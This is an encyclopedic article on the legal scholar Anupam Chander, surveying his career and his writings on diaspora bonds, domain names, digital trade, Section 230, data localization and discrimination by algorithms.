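# Anupam Chander: career and writings on internet law, trade and AI

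## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Anupam Chander (born 1967) is an American legal scholar who studies how countries regulate new technologies. He has taught at Georgetown University's law school in Washington since 2017 and is its Scott K. Ginsburg Professor of Law and Technology (Chander 2026, author note). His 2026 article, *The National Security Internet*, is about governments that restrict foreign technology on security grounds. His earlier writing includes a book on online trade, *The Electronic Silk Road* (2013), and an essay on discrimination by software, "The Racist Algorithm?" (2017).

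Chander's main field is cyberlaw, the law governing the internet and how people and companies use it. Much of it is older law that courts and legislatures have adapted to online business. For a planned survey of the law behind internet companies, Chander chose copyright, trademark, tort (the law of civil wrongs such as defamation) and privacy, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Chander Receives Google Research Award*. He came to cyberlaw from development economics and government borrowing, and both influenced his later writing.

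### Education and legal practice

Chander grew up in Oxford, Ohio. He told Georgetown Law (2018) that he and his brother used to cycle to the local university's computer lab, where he taught himself the programming language BASIC and wrote his own games. He kept programming in college. In his curriculum vitae, Chander (2025) lists four years as a programmer for an educational technology group at Harvard Law School. He earned an A.B. in economics from Harvard College in 1989.

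The economist Amartya Sen, who later won the Nobel Prize, supervised Chander's undergraduate thesis, "A Social Choice Mechanism for Destitute Communities". In an interview, the Berkman Klein Center's *Get To Know 23-24 RSM Visiting Scholar* (2023), Chander traced his interests to studying development with Sen, particularly why economic development had worked or failed and what part technology played. He described the material needs of poor people as the most urgent concern of his work, and said he worried that debate about the internet had shifted towards harms to "digital dignity" at the expense of those needs.

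Chander earned a law degree (J.D.) in 1992 from Yale Law School, where he was essays editor of the *Yale Law Journal*. He then spent two years as a law clerk, helping judges with research and drafting. He clerked for Judge William A. Norris of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in 1992–93, and for Chief Judge Jon O. Newman of the Second Circuit, which covers New York and nearby states, in 1993–94.

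From September 1994 to May 1999 he practiced at the law firm Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton in New York and Hong Kong. Many of his clients were governments that wanted to borrow abroad. He represented Guatemala and Ecuador in their first offerings of Eurobonds, which are bonds sold to international investors in a currency other than that of the country where they are sold. He also worked on privatizations, syndicated loans and high-yield corporate debt.

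### Diaspora bonds

In August 1998, while Chander was still at the firm, the State Bank of India sold government-backed, five-year "Resurgent India Bonds" to Indians abroad to raise foreign currency for imports such as oil. India had tested five nuclear bombs in May, and the United States and other countries had responded with sanctions. The rupee had fallen, and the rating agency Standard and Poor's had downgraded India's credit. In the UC Davis Business Law Journal's *Diaspora Bonds and US Securities Regulation* (2005), Chander recalled finding it peculiar that India made no attempt to comply with US securities law and would sell the bonds only to its own diaspora. He began asking questions almost at once, and his notes record a telephone interview on October 5, 1998 with an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

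The resulting article, *Diaspora Bonds* (Chander 2001), appeared in the *New York University Law Review*. When a government sells a bond, it borrows the buyer's money, pays interest for a fixed number of years, and then repays the original sum. A diaspora bond is a bond that a government aims mainly at people who live elsewhere but keep up ties to the country they or their ancestors came from.

Chander argues that a country can raise more money by borrowing from its emigrants than by asking them for gifts, even though gifts never have to be repaid. An emigrant willing to give her homeland $100 should be just as willing to lend at a below-market rate, provided that the interest she gives up is worth $100 today. The loan can be much larger than the gift, and in his illustration it is $2,000.

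India's terms give a figure of the same order. The dollar bonds paid 7.75% a year. Chander estimated that ordinary investors would have demanded about 9.3%, the 5.3% yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds plus the four percentage points that Asian governments were then paying above it. A buyer therefore gave up about 1.55 percentage points a year for five years. Assuming yearly interest payments and a discount rate of 9.3%, that loss has a present value of roughly $6 per $100 lent, so someone willing to give up $100 could lend about $1,670. India raised $4.2 billion, more than double its initial goal, including $590 million in the United States. Chander warned that a government that misspends the money ends up with more foreign debt and nothing to show for it.

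The buyers' motives are harder to explain. Emigrants may judge the risk better than rating agencies do, because they know the country and are less likely to lump it together with other emerging markets in a panic. Chander found altruism more convincing, and most of his evidence came from Israel, which has sold bonds to Jews abroad since 1951. Purchases rose during the Gulf War, when the danger to Israel was greatest. Some Israeli bonds sold between 1981 and 1997 paid a fixed 4% for fifteen years, less than US Treasury bills. At the end of 1998, holders had left $237 million of matured bonds unredeemed, although these no longer earned interest. The unredeemed bonds are weaker evidence, since people also lose or forget about old bonds. Bradley, De Lira Salvatierra and Gulati (2024) still ask the question in the subtitle of *Diaspora bonds*, "patriotism or investment?"

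Most of the article is about law. India maintained that its bonds were bank deposits, which would put them outside US securities law and spare India from registering them with the SEC. The terms also required holders of the dollar bonds to bring any lawsuit in India, under Indian law. India had reason to want this, because American procedure favors plaintiffs, American lawyers are expensive, and a borrower who sells in several countries may have to satisfy each country's disclosure rules.

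Chander set out three ways to think about such a case. A "statist" view ties each person to one state, so American law should govern sales to people in America, and an Indian American who funds India's government looks faintly disloyal because the money helps India withstand US sanctions. A "cosmopolitan" view attaches little importance to nationality, and in finance it most resembles the market approach, in which buyer and seller choose whatever law suits them. Chander preferred a "diaspora model", under which people may have loyalties to more than one country and live partly under the laws of each. For the bonds, this would mean a compromise in which courts enforce the clause that sends private disputes to India, while US regulators could still act against the issuer under US law.

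The compromise would place a heavy burden on individual investors, who would have to sue in India if the offer document was misleading. Chander acknowledged in the 2005 interview that US investors ordinarily cannot waive the protection of the securities laws. But he noted that federal appeals courts had upheld clauses requiring American investors in the Lloyd's insurance market to take their disputes to England, because English law protected them well enough, and that Indian law descends from English law. He did not know whether courts would extend the exception to India. India backed away from the tactic in October 2000, when it decided, after talks with US regulators, not to offer its next diaspora bond in the United States.

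Chander coined the term "diaspora bonds" for an instrument he described in the article as "previously unnamed", though it goes back at least to bonds that Japan and China sold overseas in the 1930s. In *Homeward Bound* (2006), he listed the bonds among the ways states court their emigrants, along with dual citizenship, voting from abroad and special visas. He noted that poor countries without a large diaspora would miss out on the capital and technology that emigrants often transfer. Ketkar and Ratha used the term in the title of their World Bank paper, *Development Finance via Diaspora Bonds* (2007), and estimated that Israel and India had raised $35–40 billion through such bonds.

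### The University of California, Davis

Chander began teaching at Arizona State University, where he was an associate professor from August 1999 to June 2000. He joined the law school of the University of California, Davis, in July 2000. The author note to "Diaspora Bonds" lists him as an acting professor, a title he held until June 2003. He later became Martin Luther King, Jr. Professor of Law.

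Chander moved gradually from finance to the internet. The Indian bonds had already raised the question of whose law governs a cross-border sale, and India had advertised them partly online. In 2002 and 2003 Chander published "Whose Republic?", which editors of cyberlaw textbooks have excerpted, and "The New, New Property", which appeared in Portuguese in a book about internet domain names. He was also a fellow of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He continued to write about finance, and in 2010 he co-wrote an article on credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default.

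His wife, Madhavi Sunder, also taught at Davis. She studies intellectual property and argues that the field should concern itself with equality and access to culture as well as incentives to innovate. The two have written together since "The Romance of the Public Domain" (2004). In 2005 they led a campaign to name a new Davis elementary school after Fred Korematsu, who had fought the wartime internment of Japanese Americans in court, and they followed it with a comic book, *Fred Korematsu: All-American Hero* (2011).

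In 2011 Chander became director of the California International Law Center, which UC Davis School of Law had founded two years earlier. He said its first purpose was to connect students with the practice of international law, according to the school's *Professor Anupam Chander to Lead California International Law Center*. Uyên P. Lê, a Davis law graduate, worked there as Free Speech and Technology Fellow. She and Chander co-wrote two 2015 articles, "Free Speech" and "Data Nationalism". "Data Nationalism" opposes laws that keep data inside a country.

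Google funded some of this work. Chander received three of the company's research awards, for 2012–13, 2013–14 and 2015–16, and was the only scholar under the heading "Policy" in its February 2014 list (Google, 2014). One award supported a test of his hypothesis that America's constitutional commitment to free speech had fostered the rise of Silicon Valley's information companies. In *Data Nationalism*, Chander and Lê (2015) also thanked Google for its support. The company had an obvious stake in both subjects, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

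Chander also had funding from the Mellon Foundation, which supports the humanities. It gave UC Davis $175,000 for a seminar called "Surveillance Democracies?", in an award that the foundation's *University of California at Davis* entry dates to June 5, 2014. Chander led the seminar with Kriss Ravetto, a film and media scholar at Davis, and Ken Goldberg, an engineer and artist at Berkeley. It ran for the academic year starting in September 2015, with graduate courses, visiting speakers and a workshop on building drones. The organizers wanted to challenge the assumption that a democracy must trade freedom for security, according to UC Davis' *Mellon Sawyer Seminar* announcement.

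### Georgetown and visiting posts

Chander first came to Georgetown as a visitor in 2017–18. He and Sunder joined its full-time law faculty in August 2018, and Chander took up the Ginsburg chair in 2021. His other visiting appointments, with the dates he gives, show the same shift towards technology.

| Date | Institution | Post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall 2003 | Cornell | Visiting professor |
| Spring 2004 | Stanford | Visiting professor; seminar on property and contract in cyberspace |
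| Spring 2008 | Yale | Visiting professor; courses on internet law and international finance |
| Fall 2008 to spring 2009 | Chicago | Visiting professor |
| From May 2019 | Tsinghua, Beijing | Distinguished visiting professor of intellectual property |
| January 2023 | University of Hong Kong | Cheng Yu Tung visiting professor |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | Institute for Rebooting Social Media, Harvard | Visiting scholar |

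At Harvard, Chander planned to study how much power an American president should have over apps and data flows. He was working on the same problem with Paul Schwartz, a privacy-law scholar. The two published "Privacy and/or Trade" in 2023 and an article on the president's authority over cross-border data in 2024. Chander has also written with Haochen Sun, of the University of Hong Kong, on data sovereignty, a state's claim to control data connected with its territory or people. Their edited volume on it came out in 2023. Chander is editing the *Cambridge Handbook of Digital Trade Law* with Mira Burri, who had earlier published chapters of his in her collections.

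As of 2026, Chander holds several outside roles alongside his Georgetown chair. According to Georgetown Law, he is an adjunct senior research scholar at Columbia's school of international affairs, a faculty affiliate of Yale's Information Society Project and a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model laws and restatements of existing law. He is also principal book reviews editor of the *Journal of International Economic Law*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists him as a board member in its profile *Anupam Chander*. He and Lê had cited ITIF's reports on barriers to data flows in 2015. His next book, *Source Code: How Law Made the Internet and Remade Our World*, is under contract with Harvard University Press.

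## Trade, speech and data on the global internet

### Who gains from open resources

Chander brought his interest in development to cyberlaw, and much of his early work in the field is about who gets the wealth that the internet creates. In *The New, New Property*, Chander (2003) discussed domain names, such as "business.com", which people type to reach a website. Network Solutions, the Virginia company that managed the names under an agreement with the US National Science Foundation, gave each one to whoever asked first. Names were free until September 1995 and then cost $100 for the first two years of registration. Business.com later sold for $7.5 million.

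Chander objected that the first-come, first-served rule for domain names, which looks fair because it is the same for everyone, rewards people who already have a computer, some money and early news of the opportunity. A company in Berkeley, California, registered KumbhMela.com, the natural address for an Indian festival that draws the largest reported gathering of people in the world. An American firm held SouthAfrica.com despite South Africa's objections. US residents held more than 40% of all names ending in .com, .net and .org.

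Chander proposed treating domain names as a resource that belongs to everyone, like the deep seabed or Antarctica, and auctioning them to fund internet access for people who lack it. A group whose work had created most of a name's value would get it without bidding, so the Yanomami people of the Amazon would not have to buy Yanomami.com. The idea had a small precedent in a fund for American internet infrastructure, which received part of the registration fee until early 1998 and collected more than $45.5 million.

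An economist might reply, following Ronald Coase, that the first owner hardly matters, because if bargaining is easy, each name will end up with whoever values it most. Chander answered that bargaining is not so easy, since owners hold out for more and people ask more for a thing they have than they would pay to get it. Even if bargaining were easy, his main complaint would remain, because bargaining would determine who uses Business.com, but the seller would still get the $7.5 million.

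A better objection, which Chander took from Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen's economics textbook, is that governments should redistribute wealth through taxes and leave property rules alone. He mentioned it in a footnote as another possible route to a just system and did not try to refute it. The objection is strong within one country but weaker across borders, because no world government exists to collect the tax. But the auction has much the same problem, and Chander left the questions of who would run it and how they would divide the money for later work.

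A year later he applied the same concern to resources that nobody owns. Many cyberlaw scholars were then defending the public domain (the ideas and information that people may use free or for a nominal sum) against expanding copyrights and patents. Chander and Sunder (2004), in *The Romance of the Public Domain*, sympathized, but thought these scholars had overlooked how unequally people can use what is free. The "romance" in their title is the belief that equal legal access brings equal use. They started from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's story of a pasture open to all, which herdsmen ruin by adding more and more cattle. A person needs cattle to gain anything from the pasture, and whoever owns the most cattle takes the most grass.

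Their clearest figures come from public databases of genetic sequences, which anyone with an internet connection could download. A Harvard Business School project found that Americans downloaded half of the data. Apart from Japan, no country in Asia, Africa or Latin America downloaded more than 1%.

Chander and Sunder were especially critical of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It protected the information that rich countries produce, such as films and new drugs, as property, but left the plant genes and traditional medicine of poorer countries free for anyone to use. A drug company could study a healer's remedy without paying and patent a product based on it. As one solution, Chander and Sunder explored "limited commons property", in which a community shares a resource among its members but can exclude outsiders or charge them.

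An American who downloads a gene sequence leaves just as much for a researcher in Kenya, and new property rights could make research more expensive for both. Chander and Sunder accepted that information, unlike grass, is not used up and that the free flow of genetic data brings large gains, but they wanted lawmakers to consider who receives those gains. Download counts are weak evidence of who benefits from the medicines, because they measure only who does the research. The patent example is stronger, because the healer's community may have to pay a monopoly price for a product of its own knowledge.

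### Trade 2.0 and *The Electronic Silk Road*

Chander calls services delivered across borders over the internet "Trade 2.0", which is also the title of his 2009 article. He argued there that the legal framework for trade, which countries developed over centuries "for a paradigm of goods", can neither enable this new trade properly nor regulate it. Officials can inspect, tax or send back a crate of shoes at a port, but they have no such checkpoint for a tax return that an accountant in Bangalore prepares for an American. The law can therefore miss harmful services. It can also block harmless ones, because older rules for services often assume that the provider has a local office or that the customer signs in ink.

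In *The Electronic Silk Road* (2013), Chander tried to open this trade while keeping it under law. *Traversing Anupam Chander’s The Electronic Silk Road*, a review on the legal commentary site Verdict, sets out his main proposals. Two of them remove obstacles. Under "technological neutrality", a country applies the same legal regime to a service whether the provider works online or offline. "Dematerialization" means accepting an electronic substitute for each physical step in a transaction, such as a signature. A third, glocalization, requires a global online service to follow local law where its users are, unless that law conflicts with international law. Chander also wanted countries to harmonize their rules so that the internet does not break up into national pieces, and companies to refuse to help repressive governments hunt dissidents.

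A French lawsuit against Yahoo shows what glocalization involves. In 2000, groups that fight anti-Semitism sued the company because French users could reach its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids. Yahoo said it could not block French users without affecting Americans. An expert panel found that Yahoo could identify French users with about 70% accuracy, and the court held that the company could comply. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the French decision unenforceable and won on free speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed the case and left the main questions open.

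The small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda brought the case that best tests the book's arguments about trade. In the 1990s it set out to become the "Las Vegas of cyberspace" by licensing online casinos. American law made it a crime to take many online bets from people in the United States, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It relied on the General Agreement on Trade in Services, under which each member lists the service markets it will open to foreigners. The United States had listed "other recreational services". In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this phrase covered gambling, although American officials insisted they had never meant it to.

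The United States also argued that its laws protected public morals, which the agreement allows. The Appellate Body accepted that purpose but ruled against the United States because a federal statute on horse racing appeared to let American companies take bets remotely while foreign companies could not. A country could therefore keep its gambling ban if it applied the ban evenly. That is close to the balance Chander wants between open trade and local law.

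The United States lost the case but did not open its market to Antigua's casinos. In 2006 Congress tightened the restrictions by banning the processing of payments for illegal gambling sites. Tariffs on American imports, the usual form of retaliation, would have mostly hurt Antigua's own people, so Antigua asked to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead. It put its losses at $3.4 billion a year, but WTO arbitrators limited the retaliation to $21 million a year. The WTO gave final permission in 2013.

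Reviewers praised the book's range and its attempt at a middle course. Chander's own page of excerpts, *Published Books*, naturally favors praise. It quotes Michael Birnhack of Tel Aviv University, who found in the book "a complex yet clear argument", and a review in *Foreign Affairs* that welcomed its suggestions for keeping the internet open while countries decide democratically what content to allow.

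Verdict's reviewer was also complimentary but doubted that the principles would work in practice. The reviewer called glocalization "squishy" and asked how anyone would persuade countries with very different histories to harmonize their laws, or persuade companies to pay for human rights lawyers. Chander had conceded that the WTO seems to have no power to strike down a local rule because it violates human rights. His more hopeful example was ALLofMP3, a cheap Russian music site that the government shut down under American pressure because Russia wanted to join the WTO. But that kind of pressure works on a country still waiting for admission, and the United States was already a member when it lost to Antigua.

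Much also depends on the exception for international law, because without it a service with users everywhere must obey every country's law, including its censorship law. Somebody has to decide when a censor has gone too far. The company would take on a judge's role if it made that decision, but the exception may not protect anyone if the local court decides.

### Silicon Valley and free speech

Chander next examined the United States, whose companies had done best from online trade. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), he argued that American judges and lawmakers deliberately reduced the legal risks for internet businesses in the 1990s, while those in Europe and Asia did not. By "Silicon Valley" he meant internet platforms, not the older chip makers.

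The largest risk was intermediary liability, an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post or do. In 1995 a New York trial court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an allegedly defamatory post about the investment firm Stratton Oakmont, because Prodigy had advertised its editorial control. The firm had initially sued for $200 million. The ruling gave other services a reason to stop moderating.

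Congress reversed it the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the section to protect even a service that knows about a defamatory post and leaves it up. A bookstore that knowingly sold a defamatory book would have no such protection.

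Section 230 does not cover copyright, but the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 contains copyright "safe harbors" for online services. A site that hosts its users' files can avoid damages if, among other conditions, it promptly removes infringing material when the owner complains. The United States also had no general privacy law, so companies were largely free to collect data about their users as long as they kept their published promises.

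To show why this mattered, Chander described a venture capital firm in about 2005 considering a start-up where people share text, photos and videos. The start-up has millions of users but is losing money. If copyright owners can sue it for everything its users copy, or if it must check each post as a newspaper would, damages and legal fees could consume a $100 million investment. American law removed much of that risk at the stage when most start-ups fail.

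Internet companies still faced legal risks abroad. Google and Yahoo feared that Japanese copyright law would make search engines illegal, so they kept their search servers for Japan offshore. A Japanese computer science professor advised his students to publish their software in other countries. European law was often uncertain. Chander noted, in a passage reproduced in AcaWiki's *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, that European lawyers in 2008 still described the liability of sites built on users' posts as unsettled. The European Court of Justice ruled only in 2011 and 2012 that courts could not order an internet provider or a social network to filter everything for copyright.

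These examples are good evidence that law changed what companies did, but weaker evidence that it caused American dominance. The United States also had a huge market with one main language and many investors willing to back risky firms. Stone (2021), in *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley’s Technological Innovation*, reviewed the scholarship and found four major factors, including business culture and close relations with research universities. Chander answers that education and money help explain why Silicon Valley did better than other parts of the United States, but not why so few rivals arose overseas. His argument holds only if Europe and Asia started with comparable money and universities.

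The timing also complicates the argument, because Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Section 230 became law, although they grew under it. China later produced Alibaba and Tencent under far stricter liability rules, with help from a government that kept many American competitors out. Permissive law was therefore not the only way to produce large internet companies. The comparison makes it plausible that liability rules contributed to the American lead, but it cannot show how much. Chander himself said he had not discovered "the DNA for economic development" and warned that laws which work in one country may fail in another.

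He also acknowledged that Section 230 worked like a subsidy borne partly by the people whom users harmed. In one case he cited, a man sexually assaulted a fourteen-year-old girl he had met through the social network MySpace. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a negligence claim against the company.

Chander thought that commerce was only one of the reasons Congress and the courts had acted as they did. In *Free Speech*, Chander and Lê (2015) traced the same three areas of law (liability, copyright and privacy) to the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. They wrote that "cyberlaw is today's speech law" and complained that textbooks on free speech gave it little attention. In 1960, civil rights supporters had to pay about $4,800 for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. Someone with a similar message can now post it online for free, as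 long as the host does not fear a lawsuit. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Free Speech*, the First Amendment shaped cyberlaw, which then gave ordinary people a cheap way to speak.

Jack Balkin (2009), in *The Future of Free Expression in a Digital Age*, had already predicted that technological design and legislation would matter more to free speech than constitutional rulings. His prediction supports Chander and Lê's view that statutes like Section 230 are important, but it gives the Constitution a smaller role than they do. Tim Wu, in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, went further and called the amendment "increasingly irrelevant" to the coercive control of political speech. It restrains governments, so it does little for speakers whom private platforms remove or other users harass into silence. Chander and Lê explain well how so many people gained a place to speak, but their account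 is less helpful on what the owners of those places may do.

### Data localization

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a technical specialist working for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the agency spied on foreign communications. Several governments responded with plans to keep data at home, which threatened the free movement of data that platforms depended on. In "Data Nationalism", Chander and Lê surveyed such measures in seventeen countries and the European Union. They defined data localization as any rule that specifically burdens the transfer of data across borders. This includes outright bans on export and requirements to keep a local copy, but also rules that require a person's consent before data about them goes abroad, and even a tax on exporting data.

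| Country | Rule | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Companies must store Russians' personal data in Russia | Privacy, national security, foreign surveillance |
| Vietnam | Internet service providers must keep at least one server in the country | Law enforcement, privacy |
| Nigeria | Technology companies must host consumer and government data locally | Economic development |
| South Korea | Nobody may export basic map data without a minister's permission | National security |
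| Malaysia | Personal data may go abroad only with consent or under another exception | Privacy and security |

Chander and Lê reject all the main reasons for requiring data to be kept within a country. On foreign spying, they note that American law restricts the NSA less abroad than at home, so moving data out of the United States may expose it to more surveillance. The agency had also reportedly placed malicious software in more than 50,000 computer systems around the world, which can be done without having staff there. Governments that complain about spying often take part in it. German intelligence reportedly passed the NSA about 500 million pieces of metadata (records about communications, such as who contacted whom) in December 2012 alone.

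They argue that gathering data in one place makes it a better target for criminals, which they call the "Jackpot" problem. A global cloud company can split a database among servers in several countries, so that a thief who breaks into one gets too little to identify anybody. They also describe a "Protected Local Provider" problem, in which a local company that the law shields from foreign competition has less reason to spend money on security. In January 2014 thieves obtained the details of more than 100 million South Korean credit cards, probably through a contractor with a USB drive, even though the data was stored in the country.

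Economic growth is the reason that appeals most directly to a poor country, and Chander and Lê answer it by pointing to costs. Building a data center cost $60.9 million on average in Brazil, against $43 million in the United States, and running it cost $950,000 a month, against $510,000. Data centers also employ few people and are filled with imported equipment. Local businesses, for their part, may lose access to cheap foreign services. SlideShare, a company with Indian origins, rented computing power from Amazon and could use ten servers one day and a hundred the next. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of the value the internet adds goes to traditional industries, so the losses would extend well beyond technology firms.

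Chander and Lê worry most about people's own governments, writing that "censorship + data localization = total control". A state that already blocks foreign information and then forces its citizens' data onto domestic servers can control what people read and also monitor what they do.

Christopher Kuner (2015), a privacy scholar in Brussels, replied directly in *Data Nationalism and Its Discontents*. He shared many of their doubts about localization but thought they had lumped together laws with very different purposes. European limits on data transfers rest on a constitutional right to data protection, and their history suggests that lawmakers mainly wanted to stop companies from escaping the law by moving data elsewhere. He thought protectionism played a smaller part. Mishra (2016), in *Data Localization Laws in a Digital World*, called localization laws a harmful trade barrier but also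 found that their policy reasons can differ between countries.

Kuner also responded on spying, arguing that a society may reasonably fear foreign intelligence services more than its own because its voters have no control over the foreign ones. This is persuasive for Germany, where voters and courts can restrain the domestic agencies, but much less so for Russia or Vietnam, where Chander and Lê's warning about the local government is strongest.

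Kuner also argued that the Jackpot problem applies to huge global data centers too. The evidence in "Data Nationalism" does not show whether local or global data centers are safer, and that probably depends more on the quality of the security than on the country. Kuner's most basic objection was that Chander and Lê had not explained why a country should not knowingly give up some efficiency for values it considers more important. This objection would hold even if every cost estimate were right. He thought they could have built a stronger case on human rights treaties, which protect the right to communicate "regardless of frontiers".

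Kuner also asked whether a country might need equipment on its own territory to enforce its law. The question is especially hard for Chander because glocalization requires foreign services to obey local law, which someone has to enforce. Chander and Lê had argued that governments mostly have the means already. A study of ten countries found that all ten could order a cloud company to hand over customers' data, in most instances even when the company stored it abroad. Treaties also allow police forces to ask each other for help. Orders for data are effective against a company with staff or assets in the country. Against a company with neither, the police depend on a foreign government's cooperation, but a localization law would be just as hard to enforce.

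## How neutral algorithms can discriminate

American privacy law, as Chander had noted, left internet companies largely free to collect data about their users. By the mid-2010s, retailers, police departments and judges were using software to make decisions about people based on many kinds of data. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale warned in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that companies kept their algorithms secret, partly through trade secret law, which could make discrimination harder to find. Chander (2017), then at UC Davis, reviewed the book in *The Racist Algorithm?* for the *Michigan Law Review*. He agreed that algorithms can discriminate but blamed the data more than the secrecy.

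The review drew on Chander's older interests. In 2003 he criticized a first-come, first-served rule for domain names that favored people who were already ahead, and he published "Minorities, Shareholder and Otherwise", an essay on minorities and corporate law. In the 2017 review, he quoted the essay's criticism of a proposed California measure that would have stopped the state from collecting racial information, leaving minorities without the records they needed to prove discrimination. He also thanked Google for an award that supported related research. Google had an interest in his conclusion that publishing code would do little good, because it keeps the details of its search ranking secret.

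US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating a protected group, such as a race or sex, differently. Disparate impact is unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the leading disparate impact case, an electricity company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Chander expected algorithms to discriminate mostly through disparate impact.

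### Programmers and human decision-makers

Chander began by arguing that a programmer is less likely to build bias into software than a manager is to act on it, and he gave six reasons. Much prejudice is unconscious, and it is less likely to get into software because programmers have to write out and document each instruction. Programmers who intend to discriminate leave evidence that colleagues, hackers or a court may find. The government had investigated the big internet companies over competition and privacy, but the record critics cited contained no deliberate racial or gender discrimination. Human decisions are also hard to inspect, and he called the human mind the "ultimate black box". An employer who cannot check criminal records may use race as a crude substitute, while a program with the actual records has less need to. Finally, institutions had often turned to formulas because they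 distrusted human judgment.

His main example of that last point is federal sentencing. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, in part because judges with wide discretion were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The resulting manual, which runs to some 600 pages, treated crack cocaine, which was more common among Black drug users, far more harshly than powder cocaine, which was more common among white users. It took 100 times as much powder as crack to reach the same sentencing threshold. The guidelines also left judges less room to consider a defendant's circumstances. Chander conceded that the example partly counts against him, because the guidelines may have made minorities worse off overall.

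The other awkward case was COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A Wisconsin man facing six years in prison complained that he could not challenge a secret formula that used group data and took his gender into account. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use the score within narrow limits. In May 2016, shortly before that ruling, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company that sells COMPAS disputed the finding.

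Both sides of that dispute can be right about the numbers. If one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a "high risk" label can be equally reliable for both groups, in that the same share of labeled people reoffend, and still be wrongly applied to a larger share of that group's members who do not reoffend. Kim (2022) notes in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a *California Law Review* article, that researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. Anyone who checks an algorithm's results therefore has to choose which results should be equal across groups.

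The reasons based on coding also apply best to software whose rules people write by hand. In machine learning, the program extracts its rules from past data and, as Kim explains, the programmer does not specify them in advance. A bias can therefore enter without anybody writing it down.

### Viral discrimination and the remedy

Chander calls this "viral discrimination", in which bias passes from real-world data into the results of a neutral algorithm. The bias can enter through the training data, from which the program derives its rules, or through the data it processes in use. Google's autocomplete is an example of the second. It suggested endings for searches based partly on what other people had typed, and UN Women based an advertising campaign on the sexist endings it suggested for phrases about women.

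Chander illustrated the first route with an imagined college that uses an algorithm to select applicants likely to do well in the job market. If employers favor white graduates, being white predicts success. Even if the college withholds applicants' race, the algorithm can use their home zip codes and high schools as proxies, because American neighborhoods and schools remain segregated. It would then favor white applicants, and the college could defend the result as objective. Such proxies are easy to find; in one study he cited, researchers used Facebook "likes" to distinguish Black from white users correctly in 95% of cases.

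If this is the usual problem, publishing the code does not help much. The college's code would not mention race and might even help the college defend itself. Chander added that published code helps people game the system, may give away trade secrets, and is too complicated for most readers and sometimes for the engineers themselves. He wanted people to examine inputs and outputs instead, meaning the data that goes in and how each group fares. He made an exception for governments, which he thought should generally have to explain an algorithm that seriously affects someone's life.

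Chander's disagreement with Pasquale was limited. He acknowledged that Pasquale knew about bad data, had asked what kinds of transparency were useful, and had written elsewhere that people could inspect an algorithm's inputs and demand outputs without disparate impacts. Pasquale's complaint about secrecy also applies to Chander's proposal, because outsiders cannot check inputs and outputs that a company refuses to release.

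As a remedy, Chander proposed algorithmic affirmative action, which means designing and checking algorithms with race and gender in view to correct for bias in the data. In his abstract, reproduced in UC Davis School of Law's *Article of the Day*, he calls for training data that includes diverse communities and continual checks for disparate impact. The review gives several examples of design choices. One company left home addresses out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in racial composition. Google switched off autocomplete for "women should". Uber hid a passenger's photo and destination until the driver had accepted the trip, and some Black passengers found it easier to get an Uber than a taxi. Another scholar, Nancy Leong, pointed out that passengers' prejudice could still lower Black drivers' ratings.

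Such a check could use the "four-fifths rule" from federal agencies' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In an invented example, a hiring program receives 300 applications and picks 78 people for interview.

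| Invented example | White applicants picked | Black applicants picked | Ratio of the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program uses zip codes | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Program ignores zip codes | 54 of 200 (27%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.89 |

The first version fails the test and the second passes. A failing ratio does not settle a case, because the employer may still show that zip codes help it choose good workers. The change also means that six fewer white applicants get an interview, a drawback that matters for the legal argument.

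### Names on résumés

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha. Chander doubted that a program would discriminate by name in this way, a prediction that researchers can test directly. He thought programmers were unlikely to teach it to recognize race from a name, since that would look like deliberate discrimination in court.

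A finding cited in Chander's own review casts doubt on the prediction. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements about arrest records, although the companies involved denied programming any such link. The prediction is even harder to defend for large language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, in which names already have associations.

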